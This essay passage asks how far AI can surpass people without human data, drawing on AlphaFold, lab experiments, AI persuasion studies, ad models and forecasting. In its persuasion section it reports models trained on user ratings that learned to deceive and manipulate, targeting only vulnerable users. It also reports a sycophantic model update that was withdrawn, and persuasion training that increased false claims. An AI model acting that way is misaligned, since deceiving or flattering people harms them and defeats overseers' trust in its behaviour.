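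Measurements of how well something works can improve a model further. *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* describes a method for training models that write protein sequences, so that they favour proteins that perform well in the laboratory. The method produced the brightest variants yet reported of a fluorescent protein called CreiLOV. During training, a predictor fitted to earlier measurements scored the model's sequences, so the laboratory didn't have to measure every one. This makes the method fast, but it depends on the predictor staying accurate as the sequences become less like those already measured.

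The start-up Periodic Labs wants to use new experiments as the reward. Contrary Research quotes its slogan, "nature is our RL environment", and describes a loop in which the company makes materials, measures them and updates its model with the results. If training needed 476 steps, as it did for the legal model in *Better Call Reward*, and each step used 64 experiments, the total would be about 30,000 experiments, or four years of work at A-Lab's pace of 21 a day. Ginkgo's laboratory tested recipes fast enough to run that many in about five months, but each step would have to wait 20 hours for its reactions to finish, and those waits alone would take 13 months. More furnaces would make training much faster at a powder laboratory like A-Lab, but at a laboratory like Ginkgo's, the reaction time would soon matter more than the number of machines.

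### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is the hardest case to classify as learning with or without human data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. In a 2020 contest on newly measured proteins, AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them, which no human expert could do from the amino acid sequence alone.

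AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 measured shapes in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. During training, it predicted the position of each atom from a protein's sequence, then adjusted itself to reduce the difference from the measured shape. This resembles imitation, but AlphaFold was learning to match measurements of nature rather than experts' predictions, so human skill at prediction did not limit its accuracy.

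DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on its own output. The first version predicted shapes for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, and DeepMind trained a new version on the high-confidence parts of these predictions together with the real measurements. This improved accuracy, but only because training on the archive had already made the first version good.

AlphaFold learned without human demonstrations, but whether it learned "without human data" depends on whether measurements made by people count. People spent half a century choosing, purifying and measuring the proteins it learned from. Replacing that archive of protein structures would cost $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from other species, which record the mutations that survived over millions of years. Its predictions are usually worse for proteins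 with few known relatives.

AI can therefore pass human level in natural science without new experiments if people have already collected enough consistent measurements of the relevant properties. Few fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank. An autonomous laboratory could build one, but this would take years for properties that take years to appear.

### An enzyme in a database

In September 2026, Anthropic announced another discovery made from existing data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the model found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies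 RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look.

An agent noticed a short piece of DNA that repeats at regular intervals next to one of these genes. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has similar repeats. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work themselves. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, and the system's function is still unknown.

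Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, claimed that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding" (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). According to his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of a New York Times article, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same published experiment that Anthropic later used. He also said he had uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them.

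Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude did not train on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Outsiders can't easily check either account. If Mestre's dates are right, a human expert made the discovery first, though the agents' search took hours while his work took years. Either way, the agents found the pattern by searching data that people had collected. This is good evidence that AI can read a huge archive quickly, but not that it has learned to do biology through experiments.

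### A thousand assays or one trial

An assay is a laboratory test that measures one property, such as whether a chemical kills cancer cells in a dish. Compare an assay that takes a day and runs on 1,000 chemicals at once with a clinical trial that follows patients for two years:

| | One-day assay, 1,000 at a time | One two-year trial | 1,000 two-year trials at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results after two years | 730,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
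| Chances to use results in the next design | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Time for ten rounds | 10 days | 20 years | 20 years |

Running 1,000 trials at once would be extremely valuable because it would show which of 1,000 existing drugs works best. But a chemist who used the results to design a better drug would have to wait another two years to find out whether it worked. This is the latency problem again, since running more trials at once doesn't make each one faster.

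The trials would also be very expensive. If each one needed 1,000 patients at $40,000 per patient, the full set of 1,000 trials would need a million patients and cost $40 billion. Rare diseases don't have a million patients to enroll.

The assay is fast and cheap because it measures something simpler than a drug's effect in patients. A chemical that kills cancer cells in a dish may also kill healthy ones, or the liver may break it down before it reaches the tumour. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although they all looked promising in earlier tests. An AI could become far better than any chemist at finding chemicals that pass the assay but only slightly better at finding medicines.

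### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

The most important reply is that a better scientist needs fewer experiments. This is clearly true in some cases. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 chemicals makes cells glow. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. A better researcher could give each chemical a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit position, each containing every chemical with a 1 in that position. If a mixture glows, the active chemical has a 1 in that position, and if not, it has a 0. The ten results therefore identify the chemical, and all ten tests can run on the same day.

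There is still a minimum, however intelligent the researcher is. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of possibilities, so identifying one of $N$ equally likely answers for certain takes $n$ tests, where:

$$n \ge \log_2 N$$

Identifying one chemical among 1,000 with yes-or-no tests takes at least ten tests, unless something is known in advance. If existing data had narrowed the list to eight, three tests would be enough. Better reasoning can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, either by choosing them well or by getting more out of existing data. AlphaFold used existing data this way on an enormous scale, and biologists now often use its predictions where they once had to measure a protein's shape.

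The evidence on whether today's language models choose experiments well is mixed. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) had a model look for changes that alter how cells look under a microscope. Over 800 repeated runs, models that were given earlier results made 53.4% more discoveries than models that relied only on prior knowledge. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) also found that feedback helped several families of language model choose which genes to test, but a smaller system trained specifically to learn from such feedback did better.

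Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, got a less encouraging result on 36 sets of recorded protein measurements. A language model began with 96 measurements, then chose 96 more in each of six rounds and revised a program that predicted the rest. It did no better than a version that made random revisions, although the test was too small to show that the two were equal. The model's revisions helped when a simple rule chose the measurements. Its choice of measurements did not detectably help, and repeated feedback was not detectably better than one recommendation at the start. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in the AI research agents they tested, which were much better at engineering than at deciding which experiments to run.

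Future models may choose much better, and a perfect choice of patients could make some clinical trials much smaller. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who recover from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to detect this. Now suppose the whole gain comes from a quarter of patients, whose recovery rate rises by 20 percentage points. If an AI could identify those patients in advance, the trial would need only about 100 in each group. That would save a great deal of money and spare many people a useless treatment. But if recovery takes two years, the smaller trial still takes two years. The AI would also need data from earlier patients to learn whom the drug helps.

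### Experiments on people

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much extra intelligence speeds up a task when other factors, such as data or the speed of the physical world, limit progress. He accepts that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed and that laws restrict experiments on people, but he still expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. A small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and he thinks more intelligence would produce many more of them. He also expects AI to find ways around the limits over time, such as laboratory methods for studying questions that now require animals or people.

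Narayanan and Kapoor are much more doubtful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that to go beyond what people know, AI will often need new experiments on people, from drug tests to changes in economic policy. These experiments can do serious harm, so the two think societies won't, and shouldn't, let them expand very quickly.

Both sides accept that experiments on people are slow, but they disagree, mainly about how many of these experiments could be avoided or shortened with better ideas. Amodei argues that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, and that a trial of a drug with a large effect would quickly show that it works. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines. In Pfizer's main trial in 2020, about 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo. After less than four months, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, compared with eight in the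 vaccine group, which left little doubt that the vaccine worked.

The example supports him, but the trial was also quick because so many people were catching the disease. An equally effective vaccine against a rare infection would have taken far longer to test. So would a drug that prevents dementia in healthy 50-year-olds, because most of them won't develop it for decades even without treatment. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but researchers still have to wait for the untreated group to get ill.

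Researchers can sometimes avoid that wait by accepting more risk. In 2021, British scientists deliberately exposed 36 young volunteers to the COVID-19 virus, and about half of them became infected. Ethics committees allow such studies only when they expect little lasting harm, which rules out most serious diseases. A government that ignored consent could run more dangerous trials, and more of them, but it couldn't make a slow disease progress faster.

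A better hope for Amodei's side is to find an early sign that reliably predicts the final outcome. Researchers had to follow patients for years to show that the amount of HIV in their blood predicts illness and death, but they only had to do this once, and afterward they could test new HIV drugs in months instead of years. AI might find many more such signs in existing medical records.

Each one would still need checking against real outcomes, because a sign that predicts health in untreated people may not predict it in people taking a new drug. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL considerably. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, more people died among those who took it than among those who didn't, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006.

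## Persuasion and feedback from people

Persuasion is one of the few strategic domains where experiments on people can be quick. Researchers can ask people within minutes whether an argument has changed their minds, whereas finding out whether a drug prevents dementia may take decades. How much an AI can learn from these experiments depends on what it is trying to get people to do.

### From opinions to actions

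A persuader might want someone to state a different opinion at the end of a conversation, still hold it months later, give up time or money, or act against their own interest. The feedback is worse for each of these goals than for the one before it.

| Outcome | Wait for the result | Cost of each result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | About 15 minutes | About £3 in participants' pay | Poor guide to later opinions and to actions |
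| Lasting opinion | Months | The same, plus finding people again | Most of the effect has faded |
| Costly action | Minutes for a petition, months for a vote | Low for small actions | Large actions are rare and often private |
| Action against one's own interest | Minutes to years | Harm to the person | Researchers can't ethically run the test |

A 14-minute conversation costs about £3 at £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. At that price, the conversations for a training run of 476 steps, with 64 conversations per step, would cost about £90,000 and delay the run by less than five days.

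Training on lasting changes in opinion would be much harder. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the average effect of a conversation with AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. If people's answers vary as much at the later date, detecting the smaller effect takes about 46 times as many people.

Small actions can also give quick feedback. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, with 14,779 people across the two.

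But the methods that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and method, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Giving facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for gaining signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they gained, so a real correlation would have been hard to detect. Even so, a system trained on stated opinions may learn little about getting people to act.

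Votes are harder still to learn from, because ballots are secret and a campaign never finds out how any one person voted.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

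| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, in which AI did slightly better than its overall average.)

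All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which is small enough to be due to chance.

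The researchers also estimated how much each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments changed opinions. The best, a coached debater, moved them by 9.9 points, four points less than AI did. AI has therefore passed human level at changing strangers' stated opinions in a typed conversation.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders were canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

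Claude's lead over the canvassers was large, but the test suited Claude. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also about as cheap as a real donation can be. And the participants had already agreed to talk for pay, whereas canvassers usually have to get someone to stop and listen first.

### Speed and facts instead of practice

These experiments used ordinary commercial models. The researchers gave them written instructions but didn't train them to persuade. The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much they can write. A human debater's average reply was 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's was 294 words and took less than a second.

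To test this explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.6. The limits also cut the number of factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

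The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they ended with fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only matched their persuasiveness. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim, either because they chose better claims or because they did something else well.

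Feedback from people contributed indirectly. The researchers told the models to rely on facts because this had worked best in earlier experiments on people. AI companies also train their models on people's ratings of answers, which may make the models more convincing as a side effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version that was probably the same size. Something in OpenAI's later training made the difference, but the company hasn't published what.

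Still, these models beat the experts without first training on thousands of scored attempts at persuasion, so a model can pass human level at a task without quick feedback on it. This weakens the first premise of the argument set out at the start, that imitation alone doesn't take a system far past its source. A model can learn facts and arguments from human text, recall and type them faster than anyone else, and beat every expert without making any new arguments. The same could happen in any domain where experts do worse mainly because they read, remember or write too slowly.

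This kind of lead is limited by how much people will read. Adults read about 250 words a minute, so a 294-word message already takes more than a minute, and a longer one would mostly make readers impatient. To persuade people much better, an AI would have to choose better things to say, and it would probably need feedback to learn what they are.

Much of the AI's lead might disappear if the debates were spoken. The human debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at around 150, and an AI that talks much faster than that is hard to follow. Nobody has yet run the same contest aloud.

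### What training for persuasion added

The 2025 study directly compared two ways of training models, copying and feedback, using dialogues from its first experiment. It included 76,977 British participants and covered 707 political issues.

In one experiment, the researchers trained open Llama models from Meta to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues. This raised persuasiveness by 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. In the other experiment, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

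Feedback thus did what copying the best examples couldn't. But the reward model added only about 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of the leading commercial models of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much. Choosing the best of 12 replies is also much weaker optimisation than a full reinforcement learning run. A full run might add much more, or it might exploit the reward model's errors, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

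Training for persuasion with the reward model also made the models less accurate, lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while training them to copy the best dialogues raised it by 4.9 points. Instructions had a bigger effect. When told to rely on facts, the newer GPT-4o made far more claims, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

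The false claims appear to be a by-product of pushing a model to produce more claims, which makes it run out of true ones sooner. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real facts. Listeners don't correct the errors, because in the later experiments against experts, participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were inaccurate. A reward based on changed opinions therefore reinforces false claims as much as true ones, and a developer who wants accuracy has to check the facts separately.

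Labelled conversations are scarce outside the large AI companies. Hackenburg's team shared only 24 example transcripts from the experiments with experts, partly because someone could use transcripts with measured effects to train persuasive models. Asking people how persuasive a message seems is a cheaper way to label it, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overstate real persuasion.

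### Learning from users at scale

A con artist may practise on a few hundred people in a lifetime, while a popular chatbot talks to far more people than any experiment can recruit. Steinhardt thought that if a million copies of a model pooled what they learned from their users, the model could become far better at manipulation than any person.

However, an AI can't learn persuasion from conversations alone. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet doesn't report a political opinion before and after the conversation. The company has to ask for that opinion or find a behaviour it can measure.

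Advertising already has such a measure in the click rate. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, Meta's model for writing advertisements. Many advertisers had tested several versions of the same advertisement, so Meta trained a reward model on which version got more clicks, then used it to train AdLlama with reinforcement learning. In a ten-week test, AdLlama's advertisements got a 6.7% higher click rate than those of a model trained only to imitate good examples. The test didn't compare AdLlama with the best human copywriters, so it doesn't show that AdLlama is better than they are.

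Meta used clicks because purchases are too rare and noisy. Suppose 1% of viewers click on an advertisement and 0.05% buy the product. By the usual statistical standard, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 160,000 viewers per version for clicks and 3.2 million for purchases. Facebook can reach enough viewers for either test, but few political campaigns can, and a campaign that did would still be learning about clicks rather than votes.

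Users' approval is easier to collect but more dangerous to train on. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to notice in an average score.

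That experiment used simulated users, but something milder happened with real ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Ratings from millions of users can thus quickly teach a model to please people. Pleasing people may help with persuasion, but a persuader often has to say things the listener doesn't want to hear.

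### Practising on simulated people

If a language model could stand in for the listener, an AI could practise persuasion as easily as it practises chess. The best evidence that this might work comes from predictions of survey experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a project that used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on people. The correlation between predicted and real effects was about 0.85 to 0.94.

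A correlation that high across many different experiments may be much lower across the messages a persuader chooses between. If the true effects in a set of experiments have a standard deviation of 5 points and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between predicted and true effects is 0.86. If the same simulator is used to choose among similar messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.32, even though its errors are the same size. Training depends on such small differences because each step compares attempts by the same model.

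*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that LLM simulations of people often get the direction of an effect right but not its strength. In one study, GPT-4 couldn't reproduce a particular person's questionnaire answers even with a detailed biography. This failure matters less for a speech to millions than for a private conversation with one official.

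Making simulated people more realistic may not help. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of 59,508 people in 62 countries. Simulations whose answers looked more like real ones were only slightly better at predicting an intervention's effect. Choosing models and instructions for realism sometimes made the predictions worse.

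In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a persuader against a simulated listener. They based their method on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about how someone can influence a fully rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. In the theory's standard example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict if that chance rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

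A perfect investigation leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts every time. No honest method can beat 60%. If $\mu_0$ is the judge's initial belief, $t$ the belief needed to convict and $q$ the share of cases that end in conviction, the judge's average belief must stay equal to $\mu_0$, and so:

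$$q\,t \le \mu_0 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q \le \frac{\mu_0}{t}$$

A rational listener who knows the persuader's method limits what any persuader can achieve, however intelligent. Real people lack this protection because they rarely know how a persuader selected the facts and often can't tell which claims are false. How far AI can surpass human persuaders therefore depends partly on how careless listeners are.

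In Cheng and You's experiment, a small Llama model argued for a claim over three rounds, and a larger Llama model played the listener and stated its view on a seven-point scale. The reward was the change in that view. Training raised the average change from 0.21 points to 0.38. The persuader had evidently learned more than the quirks of a single listener, because it also improved against two kinds of listener it had not trained with, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with one and from 0.80 to 0.87 with the other.

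However, the choice of listener affected the results far more than training did. Before training, the same persuader moved one listener by 0.21 points and another by 1.34, and a developer can't tell from these numbers which listener is more like a person. Without this training, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 moved the first listener by 1.27 points, over three times as much as the trained model did. Nobody tested whether the trained model persuades people better. In the only check with people, 45 participants read transcripts and judged whether the listener's changes of view were reasonable.

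An AI that practises persuasion only on models may learn habits that don't work on people, as happened with the agents that learned Diplomacy only from copies of themselves. Developers could correct the simulated listener with new human conversations after each round of training, which would take fewer people than training only on human conversations. But the corrections would mostly come from people's stated opinions, because those are the easiest results to collect.

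### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, claims that events are already proving this wrong. It cites a debate experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people most of the time. It also cites suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and a chatbot that may have encouraged a man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

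The debate experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't test the prediction. The other cases involve terrible harm, but they don't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a trained person would have had less influence. They are evidence that AI can be dangerous to vulnerable people, which can be true even if AI is a worse manipulator than a skilled human.

The donation result also leaves Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction untested, because a £1 bonus is a weaker test than the £20 bonus they had already found unconvincing.

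Their reason for it has held up less well. They expected people to be close to the limit of what any persuader could do, but AI changed opinions about 55% more than elite debaters did. They could reply that slow typing is one of the "minor" human limitations they meant to allow for. The researchers had disabled pasting, and a team of debaters who could paste in prepared text might well have done better. But the results leave little reason to assume that human persuaders are near a limit when more is at stake.

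The lead might still shrink in such cases. People are more likely to check claims when they have something to lose, and facts seem to change their actions less than their opinions. Con artists often succeed by building trust over weeks, where the speed of each message matters less. But an AI never gets bored with a victim and can maintain thousands of these relationships at once.

Researchers can't ethically study persuasion by persuading people to ruin themselves. A criminal gang could train a model on the results of its frauds, which provide an unusually clear reward because the money either arrives or doesn't. But if each fraud took two months to succeed, the model would get only six rounds of learning a year.

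Phishing tests are a legal but limited source of feedback on persuasion. Many companies send their own employees fake messages that try to trick them into revealing a password, and record who falls for them. The results arrive within hours, cost almost nothing, and measure success at getting something an intruder wants. But clicking on a bad link is a quick mistake. Persuading an official who understands the consequences to hand over a password is much harder, and no company tests that thousands of times.

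## Military and political strategy

Military and political strategy means choosing goals and deciding how to use armies, money, allies and promises to achieve them. It offers the least feedback to learn from of all the strategically important domains, because a government can't try out a war or a treaty before committing to it, while a company can send a fake phishing message to ten thousand employees.

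### Why wars and elections teach so little

The Correlates of War project, an academic database, lists only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Distinguishing a strategy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes about 400 trials of each, so the record would be too short even if every war had posed the same problem. Armies with muskets also faced very different problems from armies with missiles.

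Results also come late, and nobody can go back and try a different strategy. NATO countries supported the Afghan government for almost 20 years before its collapse in 2021 showed how little it could do without their support.

Even when a result comes quickly, its cause can be hard to identify. The United States sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq in 2007, and violence later fell sharply. But around the same time, many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda and a large Shia militia declared a ceasefire. Scholars still disagree about how much the extra troops contributed. An AI system rewarded for the fall in violence would credit every decision the government made in those months, including any that did harm.

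Opponents also adapt. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress that Ukraine's GPS-guided Excalibur shells at first hit their targets about 70% of the time, but that Russian jamming cut this to 6% within weeks. A system trained on accurate records from the first weeks would have been wrong about the weeks that followed. Chess players adapt to each other too, but the rules of chess stay fixed, whereas jamming changed what the shells could do.

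### Tactics, bargaining and the choice of aims

Some parts of strategy have much better feedback than others.

| Part of strategy | Source of feedback | Wait for the result | What the feedback leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics and logistics | Combat video, exercises, simulators | Seconds to weeks | Whether the battle was worth fighting |
| Forecasting | Events | Days to years, or none for past events | What another policy would have led to |
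| Bargaining | Real deals, simulated negotiations | Minutes to years | Whether the other side would have accepted less |
| Choice of aims | Later opinions of the people affected | Years to generations | Any agreed measure of success |

Tactics can offer conditions close to those that let AI pilots learn dogfighting. Reuters reported that Ukraine's OCHI system had collected two million hours of drone video by late 2024. Such video can show within seconds whether an attack hit. Logistics is also fairly easy to score, because an army can measure how much fuel arrived and when. Armies move supplies every day in peacetime, though without enemy attacks on the roads.

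Bargaining takes little compute to simulate, but an agent trained only in simulation may learn the wrong habits for bargaining with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $100 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Two agents that care only about money should settle on an offer of about a dollar, since a dollar is better than nothing. But people reject offers below $20 about half the time. An agent that learned only from copies of itself would therefore do badly with people, much as the Diplomacy program DORA did badly among programs that had learned from human games.

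AI cannot learn which aims to choose from a reward, because the aims determine what the reward should be. In 1991, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped short of Baghdad. That was a success if the aim was to free Kuwait but a failure if it was to remove Saddam Hussein, and no measurement can determine which aim the coalition should have had.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is the part of strategy that AI has practiced most and where researchers have best measured its performance. The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and result, so lower is better.

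Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will hold, and it does. Her penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. She gives a 30% chance that a minister will resign, and he doesn't, so the penalty is 0.09. Then she gives a 90% chance that a government will win an election, and it loses, so the penalty is 0.81. Despite two good forecasts, her confident mistake about the election raises her average penalty to about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% each time.

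The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average penalty is:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which is the irreducible error in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The second term is smallest when $p = q$, so the best policy is to state the true probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared AI with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters averaged 0.081, a better score than the 0.101 averaged by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, now an old model. The report projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

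### Practising on the past

A forecast about next year takes a year to score, but a developer can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened:

1. Take a language model whose training text ends on a known date, such as December 2024.
2. Collect questions about 2025 whose answers are now known.
3. Give the model only news from before each question's date.
4. Have it make several forecasts, score them against what happened, and make the better ones more likely.

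This removes the delay that makes strategy so hard to learn. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that forecasting start-ups use snapshots of past data in this way to see how different instructions or information would have changed a forecast. They can repeat this on the same question as often as they like, whereas a person who knows how an election turned out can't forecast it afresh.

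The results are still noisy. If an event had a 70% chance and then happened, a forecast of 95% scores better than the correct forecast of 70%. Such errors average out over many independent questions, but questions about the same war are related, so a hundred of them are closer to a few independent questions than to a hundred. The supply of events is also limited, and each newer model already knows the outcomes of more of them.

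Leaked knowledge of outcomes can ruin training on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways this happens. A search engine's date filter may return an article from March that its publisher updated in June. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a developer in 2026 keeps only questions with known answers, then "Will the minister resign before 2030?" can be in the set only if the minister has resigned. A model that trains on such questions learns to look for clues about the answer instead of weighing evidence. It becomes more confident and appears to predict past events very well, but questions about the future contain no such clues.

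Two experiments show that training on outcomes can work. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 on its own forecasts that had been more accurate than the human crowd's. Their full system, which also searched for news, had a Brier score of 0.179 on later questions, against 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 14 billion parameters, on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. It matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's larger o1, and its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. In simulated betting, it made a profit of more than 10%.

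Neither experiment produced a forecaster better than the best people, and it isn't clear that this kind of practice explains the progress since. The most successful recent systems mostly use commercial language models inside a program that searches for news, splits up the question and combines several answers.

### AI against the best human forecasters

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Cup each season and describes it as its most popular tournament for people (Metaculus, 2026). Bots can enter but can't win prizes. Hundreds of entrants predicted things like the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres. Other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups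 that had together raised more than $15 million.

The result surprised forecasters. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that summer at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But a Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for every season so far:

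| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

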